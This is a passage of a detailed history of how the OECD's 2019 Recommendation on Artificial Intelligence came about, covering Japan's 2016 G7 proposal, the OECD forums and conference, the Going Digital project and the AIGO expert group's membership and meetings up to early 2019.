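# How the OECD came to write principles on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2019

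## How AI reached the OECD's digital policy committee in 2016

The OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence is a short set of principles for governments and for the people and organisations that build or run AI systems. The OECD's Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and it is not legally binding. The work took about three years. In 2016 Japan made a proposal to the G7 and the OECD held a half-day forum in Paris. A conference followed in 2017, and then an expert group wrote a proposal that governments turned into the final text.

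### The OECD and its instruments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, had 35 member countries in 2016, most of them rich market democracies. It collects statistics, compares policies and writes standards. Its Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, makes the decisions, according to the OECD's terms of reference for AI experts. Below the Council, committees of government delegates each cover one subject. The committee for digital policy dates from a Council resolution of 1 April 1982 and has changed its name several times. In 2016 it was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), and since 2024 it has been the Digital Policy Committee. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, writes the papers and prepares the meetings.

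Outside groups take part in the committee through four recognised advisory bodies. Business at OECD (BIAC) represents companies, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions. The technical community has the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), and campaign groups and other non-profits have the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC). These bodies can speak and put forward experts, but the governments decide.

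A Council Recommendation usually starts in a committee. The Secretariat prepares a draft, the delegates negotiate until nobody objects, and the committee sends the text to the Council for adoption. Governments that adopt a Recommendation make a political promise to follow it, but unlike a treaty, it is not legally binding.

The OECD's most important precedent in digital policy is its privacy guidelines, which the Council adopted as a Recommendation in 1980, when most countries had no data protection law. Their core is eight short principles: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. Legislators in many countries later borrowed from them. This history is the usual argument for non-binding standards, because it shows that an early text that is short enough to copy can shape laws.

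### Japan's proposal in Takamatsu

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications, invited the group's ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) to Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, for their first such meeting in about twenty years. AI was in the news because Google's program AlphaGo had just beaten a grandmaster at the board game Go.

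Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the minister, Sanae Takaichi, would present eight principles for AI research and call for deeper discussion involving bodies such as the OECD. A day later, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) described the plan as international rules with which developers "will have to comply". Takaichi brought no binding rules to Takamatsu. Her one-page handout, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, asked governments to begin discussing an international guideline that researchers and developers would take into account. A later ministry presentation, Tsuchiya's *How to foster the sound development of AI* (2018), uses the words "non-regulatory and non-binding". The ministry may have softened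 its plan in those two weeks, but The Japan Times had not mentioned compulsion either, so The Nation's report was probably wrong.

Tsuchiya also gave the reason for going abroad with the idea: companies would offer AI services across borders, over networks. Hence the ministry's odd-sounding term "AI network system", which runs through the eight principles:

1. Transparency: people can explain and verify how the system behaves.
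2. User assistance: the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. Controllability: humans can control the system.
4. Security: the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
7. Ethics: research and development respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
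8. Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake.

Japan modelled these on the OECD privacy guidelines, according to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), and the handout also refers to the OECD's security guidelines. Takaichi's list resembles the privacy guidelines more in form than in content. Both consist of eight brief principles without legal force. Both include security and accountability, and openness in the privacy guidelines is close to transparency in Takaichi's list, but most of the privacy principles concern the handling of personal data and have no counterpart in hers. Her principles also covered only the research and development of AI systems, not their use by companies or public offices.

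In their joint declaration, the G7 (2016) ministers listed AI among emerging technologies, alongside the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. They planned to take the wider social and economic implications of such technologies into account "while remaining technology neutral". The declaration does not include the eight principles, but in an annex of projects open to collaboration, Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed a joint study of networked AI that would "discuss and share information on possible principles". The United States, Britain, France and Canada did not put their names to that item.

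In its press release on the day, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), the ministry wrote that the ministers "agreed" on data localisation, terrorism and connecting 1.5 billion more people to the internet, but it described the AI item only as something Japan "proposed". The ministry went further in June, in slides for a Japanese audience, *G7香川高松・情報通信大臣会合（伊勢志摩サミット・関係閣僚会合）報告* (2016), where it wrote that the other countries had endorsed its proposal. Tsuchiya wrote in 2018 that they had agreed to it.

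The stronger wording has some support. At the closing press conference, which the ministry transcribed in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), a reporter asked the British minister, Ed Vaizey, about the eight principles. Vaizey called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that Britain would like to help refine the principles. But no government other than Japan's committed itself to them in writing.

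At the same press conference, Takaichi said she wanted the G7 to work on AI development principles with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Both had sent observers. Later, when she described who would lead, she named Japan, Germany and the OECD but not the ITU. She did not explain the choice, though Japan had taken OECD guidelines as its models. The OECD's observer was Andrew Wyckoff, its director for science, technology and innovation, whose directorate served CDEP.

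### Why the committee chose AI

Every two years CDEP picks an emerging technology and holds a Technology Foresight Forum on it. The series began in 2005, and the previous two forums covered big data (2012) and the Internet of Things (2014). For 2016 the member countries chose AI, "with strong support" from the Japanese ministry, according to the event page (OECD, 2016). The page also gives the reasons for the choice. AI was spreading quickly and already underpinned more than half of the world's financial transactions. A program had won at Go, which experts had expected to take at least ten more years. Leading researchers were warning that policymakers still underestimated the coming changes.

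When Wyckoff opened the forum, he added that governments were already acting on AI, and mentioned the G7 ministers, the White House and two Japanese government bodies. Companies had just founded a joint body, the Partnership on AI, to discuss the technology's effects on society. He thanked the Japanese ministry for its support and for encouraging the OECD to examine the policy questions.

The OECD did not publish the date of the delegates' choice, so it is unclear whether Takamatsu prompted it or whether Japan was pressing the same idea in two places at once. It is also unclear what the "support" consisted of. It may have included money, since a slide by Wyckoff (2023), in *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance*, has the line "Annex on AI Research Guidelines which fund OECD work". But the Takamatsu annex contains no sum and no pledge on AI.

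That slide is headed "How it began: 2016 G7 in Takamatsu". It is better evidence of Japan's role than anything the ministry wrote about itself, because Wyckoff was on the OECD's side and was present. But his talk was about the G7's part in AI governance, so it would naturally begin with a G7 meeting.

Yoichi Iida, a former official of the Japanese ministry who had become chair of the OECD committee, went further on a panel in June 2025, saying that Japan had started the international discussion with a proposal to the G7 and the OECD in 2016, and that this proposal "led to" the OECD principles of 2019 (transcript in Digital Watch, *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion*, 2025). A few months later, in a timeline of Japan's contribution, he made the more modest claim that Japan had raised the need for an international discussion at Takamatsu (Iida, *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*,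 2025). In March 2026 Takaichi, by then prime minister, said that her proposal had led to the "AI R&D Guidelines" (*Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*, 2026), which are a Japanese document, not an OECD one.

The papers from 2016 fit the modest account of Japan's role well. Japan presented a written proposal to other governments, steered it towards the OECD and backed the forum at which CDEP took up the subject. "Led to" would overstate that role, because other governments were also working on AI and the committee had not yet decided to write anything.

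### The forum of 17 November 2016

The forum lasted half a day at the OECD Conference Centre in Paris and was chaired by Jørgen Abild Andersen, the chair of CDEP. Hirano (2016), in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, told the Japanese ministry that people had to stand, although he had heard that these events usually had empty seats. The fullest account is the OECD's summary, published in February 2017 after the invited speakers had reviewed it. The summary often omits who held which opinion, so some disagreements have a named speaker on only one side.

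Eleven people gave talks. The first panel, on the technology, consisted of Yves Demazeau of the French research organisation CNRS, the consultant Olivier Ezratty, Jonathan Sage of IBM, Ophélie Gerullis of Facebook and Lynette Webb of Google. Yuko Harayama, of the Japanese Cabinet Office's science council, then spoke by video from Tokyo. The second panel, on policy, consisted of Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, Cyrus Hodes of The Future Society (a policy group at Harvard's Kennedy School), Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft and Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University. Four of the eleven worked for large American technology companies and three came from Japan. No trade unionist was on the programme, although the effect of AI on jobs came up repeatedly.

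Transparency was among the strongest themes. Speakers wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and to contest both the inference and any decision based on it. They thought transparency was especially needed where algorithms affect people directly or run critical infrastructure. But Webb pointed out that, with the methods of the time, more accurate models were harder to understand. Publishing code that a machine has produced helps little if nobody can read it. Some participants therefore preferred "explainability", meaning an account that a person can follow. Kurosaka proposed "reasonable transparency", under which users and experts would work out together when a system is behaving normally. This is more of a process than a standard, and it leaves open who decides what is reasonable.

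Some speakers worried that AI would increase inequality because the few companies and governments with the data and money would take most of the gains. Hodes described a winner-takes-all race and wanted to redistribute from winners to losers, possibly through a universal income. Bryson thought redistribution would be the largest AI issue. She added that digital companies serve the whole world but pay tax in at most one country, and often little even there, because they exchange information that has no clear price. Webb, speaking for Google, replied that the company gave away its machine learning software, TensorFlow, as open source. This only partly addresses the worry, because free software does not supply the data or the computing power.

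Ezratty reported that forecasts for jobs varied widely. He expected repetitive work to disappear first, and his list included doctors as well as cashiers, accountants, drivers and factory workers. Hodes did not know whether to expect a wave of new occupations or mass unemployment. Sage said that IBM preferred the phrase "augmented intelligence" because its systems help professionals rather than replace them. Bryson doubted that AI would cause unemployment, reasoning that people who earn money spend it and so create work for others. She feared that AI would make workers more interchangeable and let employers hire less skilled ones, a loss that would not appear in unemployment figures.

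Participants argued less about liability. They held that a person or a company should answer for it if a driverless car kills someone, and cited Google's statement that it would accept liability for its own vehicles. Bryson explained that if the law treated a robot as a person, a company could shift its debts and legal responsibility onto the machine, and perhaps escape tax as well. Hirano tested the draft principles, above all transparency, on an imagined case in which a driverless car on a bridge must either minimize casualties or protect its own passengers.

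### Disputes over general AI and bans

The OECD had announced on its event page that the discussion would focus on "applied AI", meaning systems for specific tasks. It set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to act as intelligently as a human across all tasks, as a more distant prospect. Several participants nevertheless felt that policymakers could not ignore AGI.

Bryson called it a myth. She defined intelligence as doing the right thing at the right time, which requires an agent to search through possible actions. Their combinations multiply so fast that no mind, natural or artificial, can try them all. Humans cope because they pass solutions on to one another, and machine learning works because it mines the solutions that people have already stored in their culture. Engineers also confine a system to actions that make sense for its purpose. This is a good argument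 against a machine that can do anything, but it is weaker against a machine that can do whatever a person can, since people face the same problem and manage.

The OECD recorded no argument from the other side beyond the possibility itself, but the longer view had some support from Japan. In Takamatsu, Takaichi had repeated the prediction that AI would one day match human intelligence. Kurosaka's slides, which Hirano attached to his report, list among the risks to human dignity a "technological singularity" that overturns human-centred values.

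Participants also disagreed about whether to ban some uses of AI. Some thought certain uses, such as autonomous weapons, might have to be banned outright. Others preferred to identify critical or dangerous areas in which a human would have to step in. Some thought machines that simulate emotions also called for safeguards. Webb listed whether AI should stay out of some areas altogether as an open question. Hodes wanted governments to bring defence companies together to discuss the ethics of killer robots, a much weaker measure than a ban.

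Several speakers encouraged the OECD to write general guidelines. Some wanted international ones, even if products then took longer to reach the market. The difficulty was that ethics, and the laws that codify ethics, are often national. One participant observed that Europeans talked mostly about privacy and fundamental rights, and North Americans about discrimination. Participants cited three existing lists of principles. Hirano brought Japan's eight. Bryson recommended five for robots from a British research funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the first of which is that nobody should design robots as weapons. Kutterer quoted six from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. All three lists include privacy, but only Nadella's has a principle against bias.

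Hirano told his ministry that participants broadly favoured the Japanese principles and that their comments focused on transparency, ethics and controllability. The OECD's summary includes the call for guidelines but no assessment of Japan's eight principles. Hirano was reporting to the proposal's sponsors, so his account of the reaction deserves some caution.

### The timetable

Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's division on digital economy policy, closed the forum with a plan. In the OECD's version, the staff would do analytical work on AI in 2017 and convene a discussion with all stakeholder groups that September. If CDEP's members agreed, the OECD could then consider developing guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. It would build on work under way in countries such as Japan, the United States and Britain, and on private initiatives such as the Partnership on AI.

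Hirano's version, which he presented in Tokyo four weeks after the forum, is similar but gives Japan a larger role. It starts with Japan's proposal for an international guideline, and the 2017 event is a symposium that the OECD and Japan would host together in September or October. CDEP would discuss the matter that November and, if the reactions were positive, the OECD would move towards a Recommendation in 2018. Hirano did not mention the American and British work, or the softer option of "guidance". Neither version is a verbatim record of what Carblanc said, but they agree that the staff could do preparatory work in 2017 and that there would be no Recommendation unless the committee's governments wanted one.

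## The Going Digital project and the decision to seek AI principles

CDEP had taken up AI before the Going Digital project began in 2017, but the OECD prepared for a decision on AI largely within that two-year project, which studied how digital technology was changing economies and public policy. Accounts of the OECD's AI work therefore often start with Going Digital. For example, the Czech Academy of Sciences' law institute opens its overview of the OECD's AI publications with the project's launch and calls AI one of the project's topics.

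### When Going Digital began

The OECD has given two dates for the project's launch. Gurría (2019), then the OECD's secretary-general, told the project's closing summit that ministers meeting in Cancún in 2016 had "launched the OECD Going Digital project" and that work had started in 2017. *Going Digital in a Multilateral World* (2018), an interim report to ministers, says the OECD launched the project in January 2017, "building on" a declaration by 41 countries and the European Union at the Cancún meeting in June 2016. According to OECD slides, the launch took place on 12 January 2017 at a conference in Berlin that the OECD held with Germany's G20 presidency. About 300 participants were expected at the conference, according to de.digital (2017), a German government website.

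The January date is the better one. The interim report lists eight commitments that ministers made in Cancún, including widening broadband access, supporting open technical standards, writing privacy strategies and teaching digital skills. AI is not in any of them. Gurría was probably simplifying the story for a speech by treating the political impulse from Cancún as the project's launch.

CDEP held its forum on AI on 17 November 2016, two months before Berlin. Even by Gurría's dating, the project came too late to have brought AI to the OECD, because Japan had made its proposal in Takamatsu in April, before the ministers met in Cancún. A later timeline of the OECD's AI work, in its *AISIS outcomes*, also starts with Takamatsu. Going Digital made the work on AI part of a larger project, with more committees involved and ministers waiting for results.

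### How the project worked

The OECD's *Going Digital* (2017), a flyer for the launch, describes a gap between "Technology 4.0" and "Policy 1.0". Many laws were written for a world of physical goods and borders, and ministries tended to respond to new technology separately. A transport ministry that restricts ride-sharing, for instance, may make it harder for people without cars to get to work. The OECD wanted its committees to examine such effects together.

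CDEP led and coordinated the project. The flyer justified this by citing the committee's record of non-binding standards on privacy (1980), cross-border data flows (1985), cryptography (1997) and internet policy (2011). It also named the G7 meeting in Takamatsu as one impetus. The interim report refers to 14 core committees, including those for competition, tax, trade, education and employment. Gurría spoke of ten directorates and "more than 14" committees, so others probably joined along the way.

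The work had three parts, which the OECD called pillars:

1. A common framework for all policy areas. It included seven "vectors" of digital change, such as "scale without mass", which means that a company can grow worldwide without acquiring many physical assets.
2. Studies by each committee in its own field, under its own programme of work for the 2017–18 budget period.
3. Modules on questions that cut across several committees, for small teams from different parts of the Secretariat.

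The flyer proposed five modules, on jobs and skills, competition, measurement, well-being and policy design, but none on AI. It mentioned AI mainly as one of the technologies behind the seven vectors, along with cloud computing and big data analytics. The well-being module came closest to covering AI, with a question about the trade-offs between machine learning and ethical, legal and political concerns. By May 2018 four modules remained, and there was still none on AI.

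The AI work belonged to the second pillar. This may have helped CDEP, which could pursue the subject under its own programme without first agreeing on a position with 13 other committees. The project also left open the possibility of a formal standard. The flyer envisaged "recommendations on select policy issues", and the interim report listed "one or more possible OECD Council Recommendations" among the outputs without naming a subject.

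### The AI work of 2017

The interim report's list of completed and current studies includes one on AI's possible impacts and how the OECD might help develop a "human-centred approach". This study was probably unfinished, since it is the only item in its pillar without a document number or a link. Other studies on the list dealt with AI in particular industries: driverless trucks, industrial robots and automated advice for pension savers. The report also gives new OECD estimates that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation within 15 to 20 years, and that another 31% could change significantly.

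The main published work was in the *Digital Economy Outlook 2017*, a general OECD report that covered AI among other emerging technologies. The interim report condensed this material, with additions by the Secretariat, into half of a text box, and the other half covered blockchain. The definition of AI came from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who described intelligence as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment".

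Most of the policy problems in the box were familiar from the 2016 forum. The box illustrated transparency with the cases of a person who wants to know why a bank refused them credit and an investigator who needs to know why a driverless car braked. Competition was a newer concern. If rival companies let algorithms set their prices, the algorithms might keep prices high without any agreement, or even human contact, between the companies. This would be hard to prosecute because competition law usually requires an agreement.

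### Calls for an OECD instrument

Some OECD leaders wanted more than analysis from early on. In March 2017 Douglas Frantz, a deputy secretary-general, proposed at a business conference in Washington that the OECD work towards "some sort of policy instrument" on AI, according to USCIB's *Washington Conference Looks at OECD’s Role in Fostering Digital Transformation*. USCIB, the United States Council for International Business, represents American companies at the OECD.

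That September, the G7 ministers for ICT and industry met in Italy and declared, "We share the vision of human-centric A.I.", as quoted in IP-Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018). The term was already in use at the OECD. Carblanc had closed the 2016 forum by noting a consensus on the need for human-centric AI. In Takamatsu, four of the seven governments had stayed out of Japan's project on AI, so the ministers' endorsement of a common aim was a real step for the G7.

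The declaration also gave the OECD a role. Frantz (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that it had "mandated" the organisation to help keep up a dialogue with stakeholders, raise awareness of the human-centric approach and direct efforts towards socially beneficial AI. "Mandated" is a strong word, and Frantz was promoting an OECD conference at the time. He described the task as holding a discussion and did not mention principles.

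### The conference of October 2017

The conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", took place in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, about a month later than Carblanc had planned. It was much larger than the 2016 forum, and CSISAC (2017), the civil society advisory body, counted more than 40 speakers.

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gave the opening remarks. After an overview of AI research based on the *Digital Economy Outlook*, speakers presented uses of AI, including in scientific discovery, satellite data and music composition. Governments, particularly Asian, Nordic and Baltic ones, described their plans. Other sessions covered work, transparency and ethics, liability and competition.

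Trade unions, absent from the programme in 2016, now took part. Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international federation, appeared in the labour market session, for which the OECD's *Future of Work* (2017) lists six speakers. Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC, the trade union advisory body, spoke in the closing session.

Speakers again disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. Kasparov remarked that he was probably the first knowledge worker to lose his job to AI, but in his prepared text, *Artificial Intelligence* (Kasparov, 2017), he called the takeover of labour by machines good news and "nothing less than the history of human civilization". According to Zahn's *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies*, speakers from universities and companies argued that AI mostly helped people at work and did not yet replace them. Zahn, who had been a consultant to the OECD's digital government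 team, added that the statistics supported both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. Kiviniemi, another deputy secretary-general, said shortly afterwards that people tended to be very worried about what would happen in the workplace.

Kiviniemi gave an example that favoured the optimists. In detecting breast cancer, pathologists working alone had an error rate of 3.5% and algorithms alone 7.5%, but the two together had an error rate of 0.5%. This was good evidence for combining people and machines at the time, but weaker evidence about future jobs, because the case for keeping the pathologist held only while the machine remained less accurate than the pathologist.

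Companies also warned governments against making policy for science-fiction scenarios when the companies' own systems still struggled with practical problems, such as interpreting human input or what was on the road ahead. This was a reasonable objection to rules for machines that did not exist, but it did not apply to opaque algorithms and bias, which researchers at the conference acknowledged as existing problems. On safety, security and privacy, speakers took a middle position that the concepts in existing law were still useful but the rules needed adapting.

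Some proposals concerned the design of the systems themselves. Engineers usually give an AI system an objective and have it optimise that, which goes wrong if the objective leaves out something people care about. With a technique called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system would instead infer people's preferences from how they react to different outcomes, then aim for results that fit those preferences. Speakers also presented existing principles, including those of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

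The four advisory bodies joined the closing session. Marc Rotenberg, speaking for CSISAC, made the most specific request, asking for a comprehensive OECD policy framework for AI similar to the privacy guidelines. He also wanted algorithms to be transparent so that the public could hold those who use them accountable. Byhovskaya asked for human control over AI and for training, and raised the issues of market concentration and data ownership. ITAC, the technical body, suggested standards and certification for algorithms but cautioned that open access would not always be possible. CSISAC's account of the session leaves out what BIAC, the business body, said.

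CSISAC quotes Frantz as summing up a consensus among the participants on the need for a broad conversation "with many stakeholders". Zahn also found "an astonishing amount of consensus" on a global dialogue, and wrote that action should follow it soon, before technical progress fixed the direction of development and made AI harder to govern. The OECD's summary of the conference goes further and reports broad agreement that AI called for "national and international policy frameworks". But the OECD published that summary in August 2018, after CDEP had made its decision, so the earlier accounts are the safer guide. According to them, the conference agreed to keep talking, and some participants pressed for principles.

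The summary gives more detail on what speakers wanted from governments. They wanted governments to make AI easier to adopt, both to support growth and to help with problems such as climate and health. They also wanted governments to help workers acquire new skills and to put safeguards in place so that people benefit broadly. In Zahn's account, education was urgent because school systems change much more slowly than the technology.

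The OECD and the Japanese ministry held a session with the same title at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, on 20 December. According to the forum's report, they organised it jointly and Wonki Min, a South Korean deputy minister who now chaired CDEP, moderated. Japan's vice-minister, Masahiko Tominaga, argued there that governments needed to hold international discussions about the lack of transparency and the loss of control.

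### The decision of May 2018

In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form an expert group on AI, the technology policy blog Project DISCO later reported. The committee and its working parties met from 14 to 18 May, according to USCIB's *Highlighting Key Activities, April* (2018), so the decision almost certainly dates from that week. American companies, including Microsoft, AT&T and Verizon, took part through BIAC and commented on the AI project.

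The experts were to work out the scope and content of possible principles, with a view to a draft Council Recommendation in 2019. In the autumn, TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* described the Recommendation as the aim of the work. The Secretariat was more cautious in its slides for a meeting of parliamentarians on 10 October 2018. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018) referred to principles "in view of OECD Council Recommendation on AI?", with a question mark. The caution was justified because governments still had to negotiate a text and could have refused one.

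Perset and Nishigata wrote that the purpose was to foster "trust in and adoption of AI". The OECD linked the two because people and companies are unlikely to use systems they do not trust. Similarly, the introduction to the finished text, the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), names innovation and trust as its aims.

Speed was another reason. Perset and Nishigata concluded from the events of 2016 and 2017 that AI was transforming the economy and society more deeply and quickly than expected, and that governments should move fast too. They pointed out that investment in AI start-ups had nearly doubled in 2017, to 15 billion dollars. AI's share of private equity investment in start-ups had risen from 3% in 2011 to 12%. Frantz had also argued that accountability, privacy and discrimination were too important to leave to companies, however well-meaning.

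These are the OECD staff's reasons. It is less clear what persuaded the delegates, or whether any objected. Non-binding principles had an obvious appeal after the arguments of October 2017, because they let governments act early without writing detailed rules for a technology that was still changing.

The work was now behind the 2016 timetable, which had placed a possible draft Recommendation in 2018. CDEP decided in 2018 to seek principles, but the draft moved to 2019. Part of the delay came from adding an expert group, which Carblanc's plan had not included.

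### AI in the second phase

By October 2018 the Secretariat had three AI projects under way: the principles, an analytical report and a policy observatory. Perset and Nishigata used Going Digital's framework to organise the policy questions under access, use, innovation, jobs, society, trust and market openness. Access, for example, covered whether small companies could obtain data and computing power, and trust covered transparency, privacy and liability.

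The observatory was to collect evidence on AI policy, advise governments and bring in outside groups. Going Digital had no module on AI in January 2017, but TUAC described the observatory as a pillar of the project's second phase. Perset and Nishigata expected it to open in 2019, and Informa Connect, a conference organiser, still gave late 2019 as the date after the Council had adopted the Recommendation.

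## Who sat on the expert group and how it worked

The expert group that CDEP agreed to form in May 2018 was called AIGO, short for "AI Group of experts at the OECD". CDEP set it up as an informal group, so it could advise the committee but not make decisions. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and ended by proposing a set of principles.

### Nominations and the chair

Government delegations and the four advisory bodies nominated most of the experts, and the Secretariat invited the rest, as Perset and Nishigata told parliamentarians in October 2018. After the first meeting, TUAC, which nominated two people, referred to "a handful of invited experts", but the published list has 13 invited experts, almost a quarter of the members. Either TUAC was using "handful" loosely or the Secretariat invited more people after September.

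It is unclear whether AIGO had written rules on nominations. The OECD's terms of reference for the network of experts that succeeded it in 2020 allow each member country and each advisory body two experts per group. AIGO cannot have had the same limit in 2018, because the United States and Korea each had three members and the business body had four.

Wonki Min, a vice-minister at Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the expert group, AIGO, and CDEP, the committee that would receive the group's proposal. This probably helped AIGO write something governments could accept, but it also kept the experts close to the governments they were advising. Korea's vice-minister Cho later named both posts as part of the country's contribution to the principles, at an event summarised by the OECD (2021).

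### The members

The OECD's list of participants has 55 members, including the chair:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Delegations of 20 OECD countries | 27 |
| Delegations of Russia (2), Singapore (1) and the United Arab Emirates (1) | 4 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
| Invited experts | 13 |

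Governments and the Commission supplied 33 members, or 60%. Not all were officials. Japan sent two professors, Susumu Hirano and Osamu Sudoh, and New Zealand sent a university lecturer, Olivia Erdelyi. The three Americans were Adam Murray of the State Department, Fiona Alexander of the Commerce Department and Jim Kurose. Kurose ran computer science at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, and also worked on AI in the White House science office.

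The technical community's only member was Konstantinos Karachalios of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. Marc Rotenberg, one of the two civil society members, headed the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington. He and both trade union members, Anna Byhovskaya and Christina Colclough, had spoken at the 2017 conference.

The OECD's list gives no employer for two of the four business members. USCIB later wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had taken part, which supplies the two missing employers. The same four companies had provided speakers for the 2016 forum.

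Two people who spoke in 2016, Hirano and Cyrus Hodes, also returned. Hodes, who had spoken for The Future Society, now represented the United Arab Emirates as an adviser to its minister for AI. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of The Future Society, was among the invited experts.

The Secretariat invited 13 experts, mainly from AI laboratories and universities. Jack Clark was policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding co-led the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Jason Stanley of Element AI, Michel Morvan of Cosmo Tech and Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Israel also worked at least partly for companies. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had two experts each, and the French research institute INRIA had one. Miailhe and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum came from civil society. The remaining expert was Moez Chakchouk, an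 assistant director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

The OECD also thanked nine other contributors. One, listed as "Doug Franz", was presumably Douglas Frantz, the former deputy secretary-general.

### The two subgroups

AIGO set up two subgroups for questions that needed more technical work than the full group could easily do. The first, "What is AI", had to settle what the principles would apply to. Its co-moderators were Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator. The second, "AI system lifecycle", described the stages a system passes through, from design to operation. Kurose moderated it with Nozha Boujemaa, a director of research at INRIA.

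In *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Javier Juárez Mojica, respecto a su participación*, a report to his fellow commissioners, Juárez Mojica (2019) wrote that the definition of AI had to be technically robust, understandable to non-specialists, and flexible enough to survive later innovation. These requirements are in tension, since a precise description of the methods of 2018 could soon be out of date, while a very general one might cover ordinary software.

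Eight outside specialists advised the subgroups. They included Michael Witbrock, who led a machine reasoning team at IBM, and John Shawe-Taylor, head of computer science at University College London. Three others worked on technical standards. Wael Diab chaired the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), Grigory Marshalko was an ISO expert on security and AI, and Ali Hessami worked on ethics standards at the IEEE. Their involvement made it more likely that engineers would recognise the OECD's terms. The OECD did not record which subgroup each specialist advised.

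### Two meetings in Paris

AIGO first met on 24 and 25 September 2018. According to TUAC, the principles would range from democratic values to the operation of AI systems and guidance for policymakers. Two weeks later Perset and Nishigata presented an outline with the same three parts:

1. General principles, such as inclusive growth, human values, transparency and accountability.
2. Operational principles for designing, developing and running AI systems.
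3. Principles for policy frameworks, such as access to data and international cooperation.

The Secretariat may well have brought this structure to the meeting, since it appeared on the slides so soon afterwards, but TUAC's account does not settle the question.

By its second meeting, at the OECD's headquarters on 12 November, the group had draft principles to review. The best account of the meeting is Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting of the AI expert* (2019), a news item about the university's own staff. Hirano and Sudoh presented two texts from Japan's communications ministry, the 2017 draft guidelines for AI research and development and the July 2018 draft principles for the use of AI. Japan's Takamatsu proposal had not covered the use of AI. They also reported on separate principles that the Japanese Cabinet Office was preparing, and pressed for the OECD's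 draft to reflect all this work.

Chuo University called the meeting "a great success" and wrote that members from other countries recognised Japan's contribution. This shows that Japan lobbied for its texts inside the group, but not that the group changed anything as a result. The university did not identify any passage that came from the Japanese drafts or say what the other members proposed.

### MIT, January 2019

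The third meeting took place at MIT alongside the AI Policy Congress, a public-policy conference held on 15 January. World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*, a notice about Dixon's participation, lists the AIGO meeting for 15 to 17 January. MIT News described a two-day OECD meeting alongside the congress, so the experts probably held their own sessions on the 16th and 17th. MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative hosted the meeting. Taylor Reynolds, one of the invited experts, was the initiative's director of technology policy.

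At the congress, members of AIGO presented their draft principles to policymakers, technical experts and executives, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*. The participants and hosts mention no other presentation of the draft to outsiders. The panels covered transport, manufacturing, healthcare, criminal justice and defence. The MIT professor Antonio Torralba spoke about how biased data undermines users' trust. MIT CSAIL also noted the possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which Webb of Google had raised in 2016.

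On the panel about international consensus, Sudoh described Japan's work on its own principles, especially those on education. This comes from 人間中心のAI社会原則会議's *国内外の動向* (2019), a briefing for the Japanese government council he chaired.

The OECD's experts also had half a day of hands-on training in machine learning, according to Biometric Update's *Inaugural MIT AI Policy Congress promotes government engagement*. This was sensible preparation, since many of them were specialists in policy or law. The Michael Dukakis Institute, summarising a New York Times report on the three days at MIT, wrote that policymakers there agreed AI should be allowed to flourish. Daniel Weitzner, who led the host institute, argued that people would not trust the technology unless governments played a role. These views came from the wider gathering, and no published account describes what AIGO discussed in its own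 sessions or how it changed the draft.

### Dubai, February 2019

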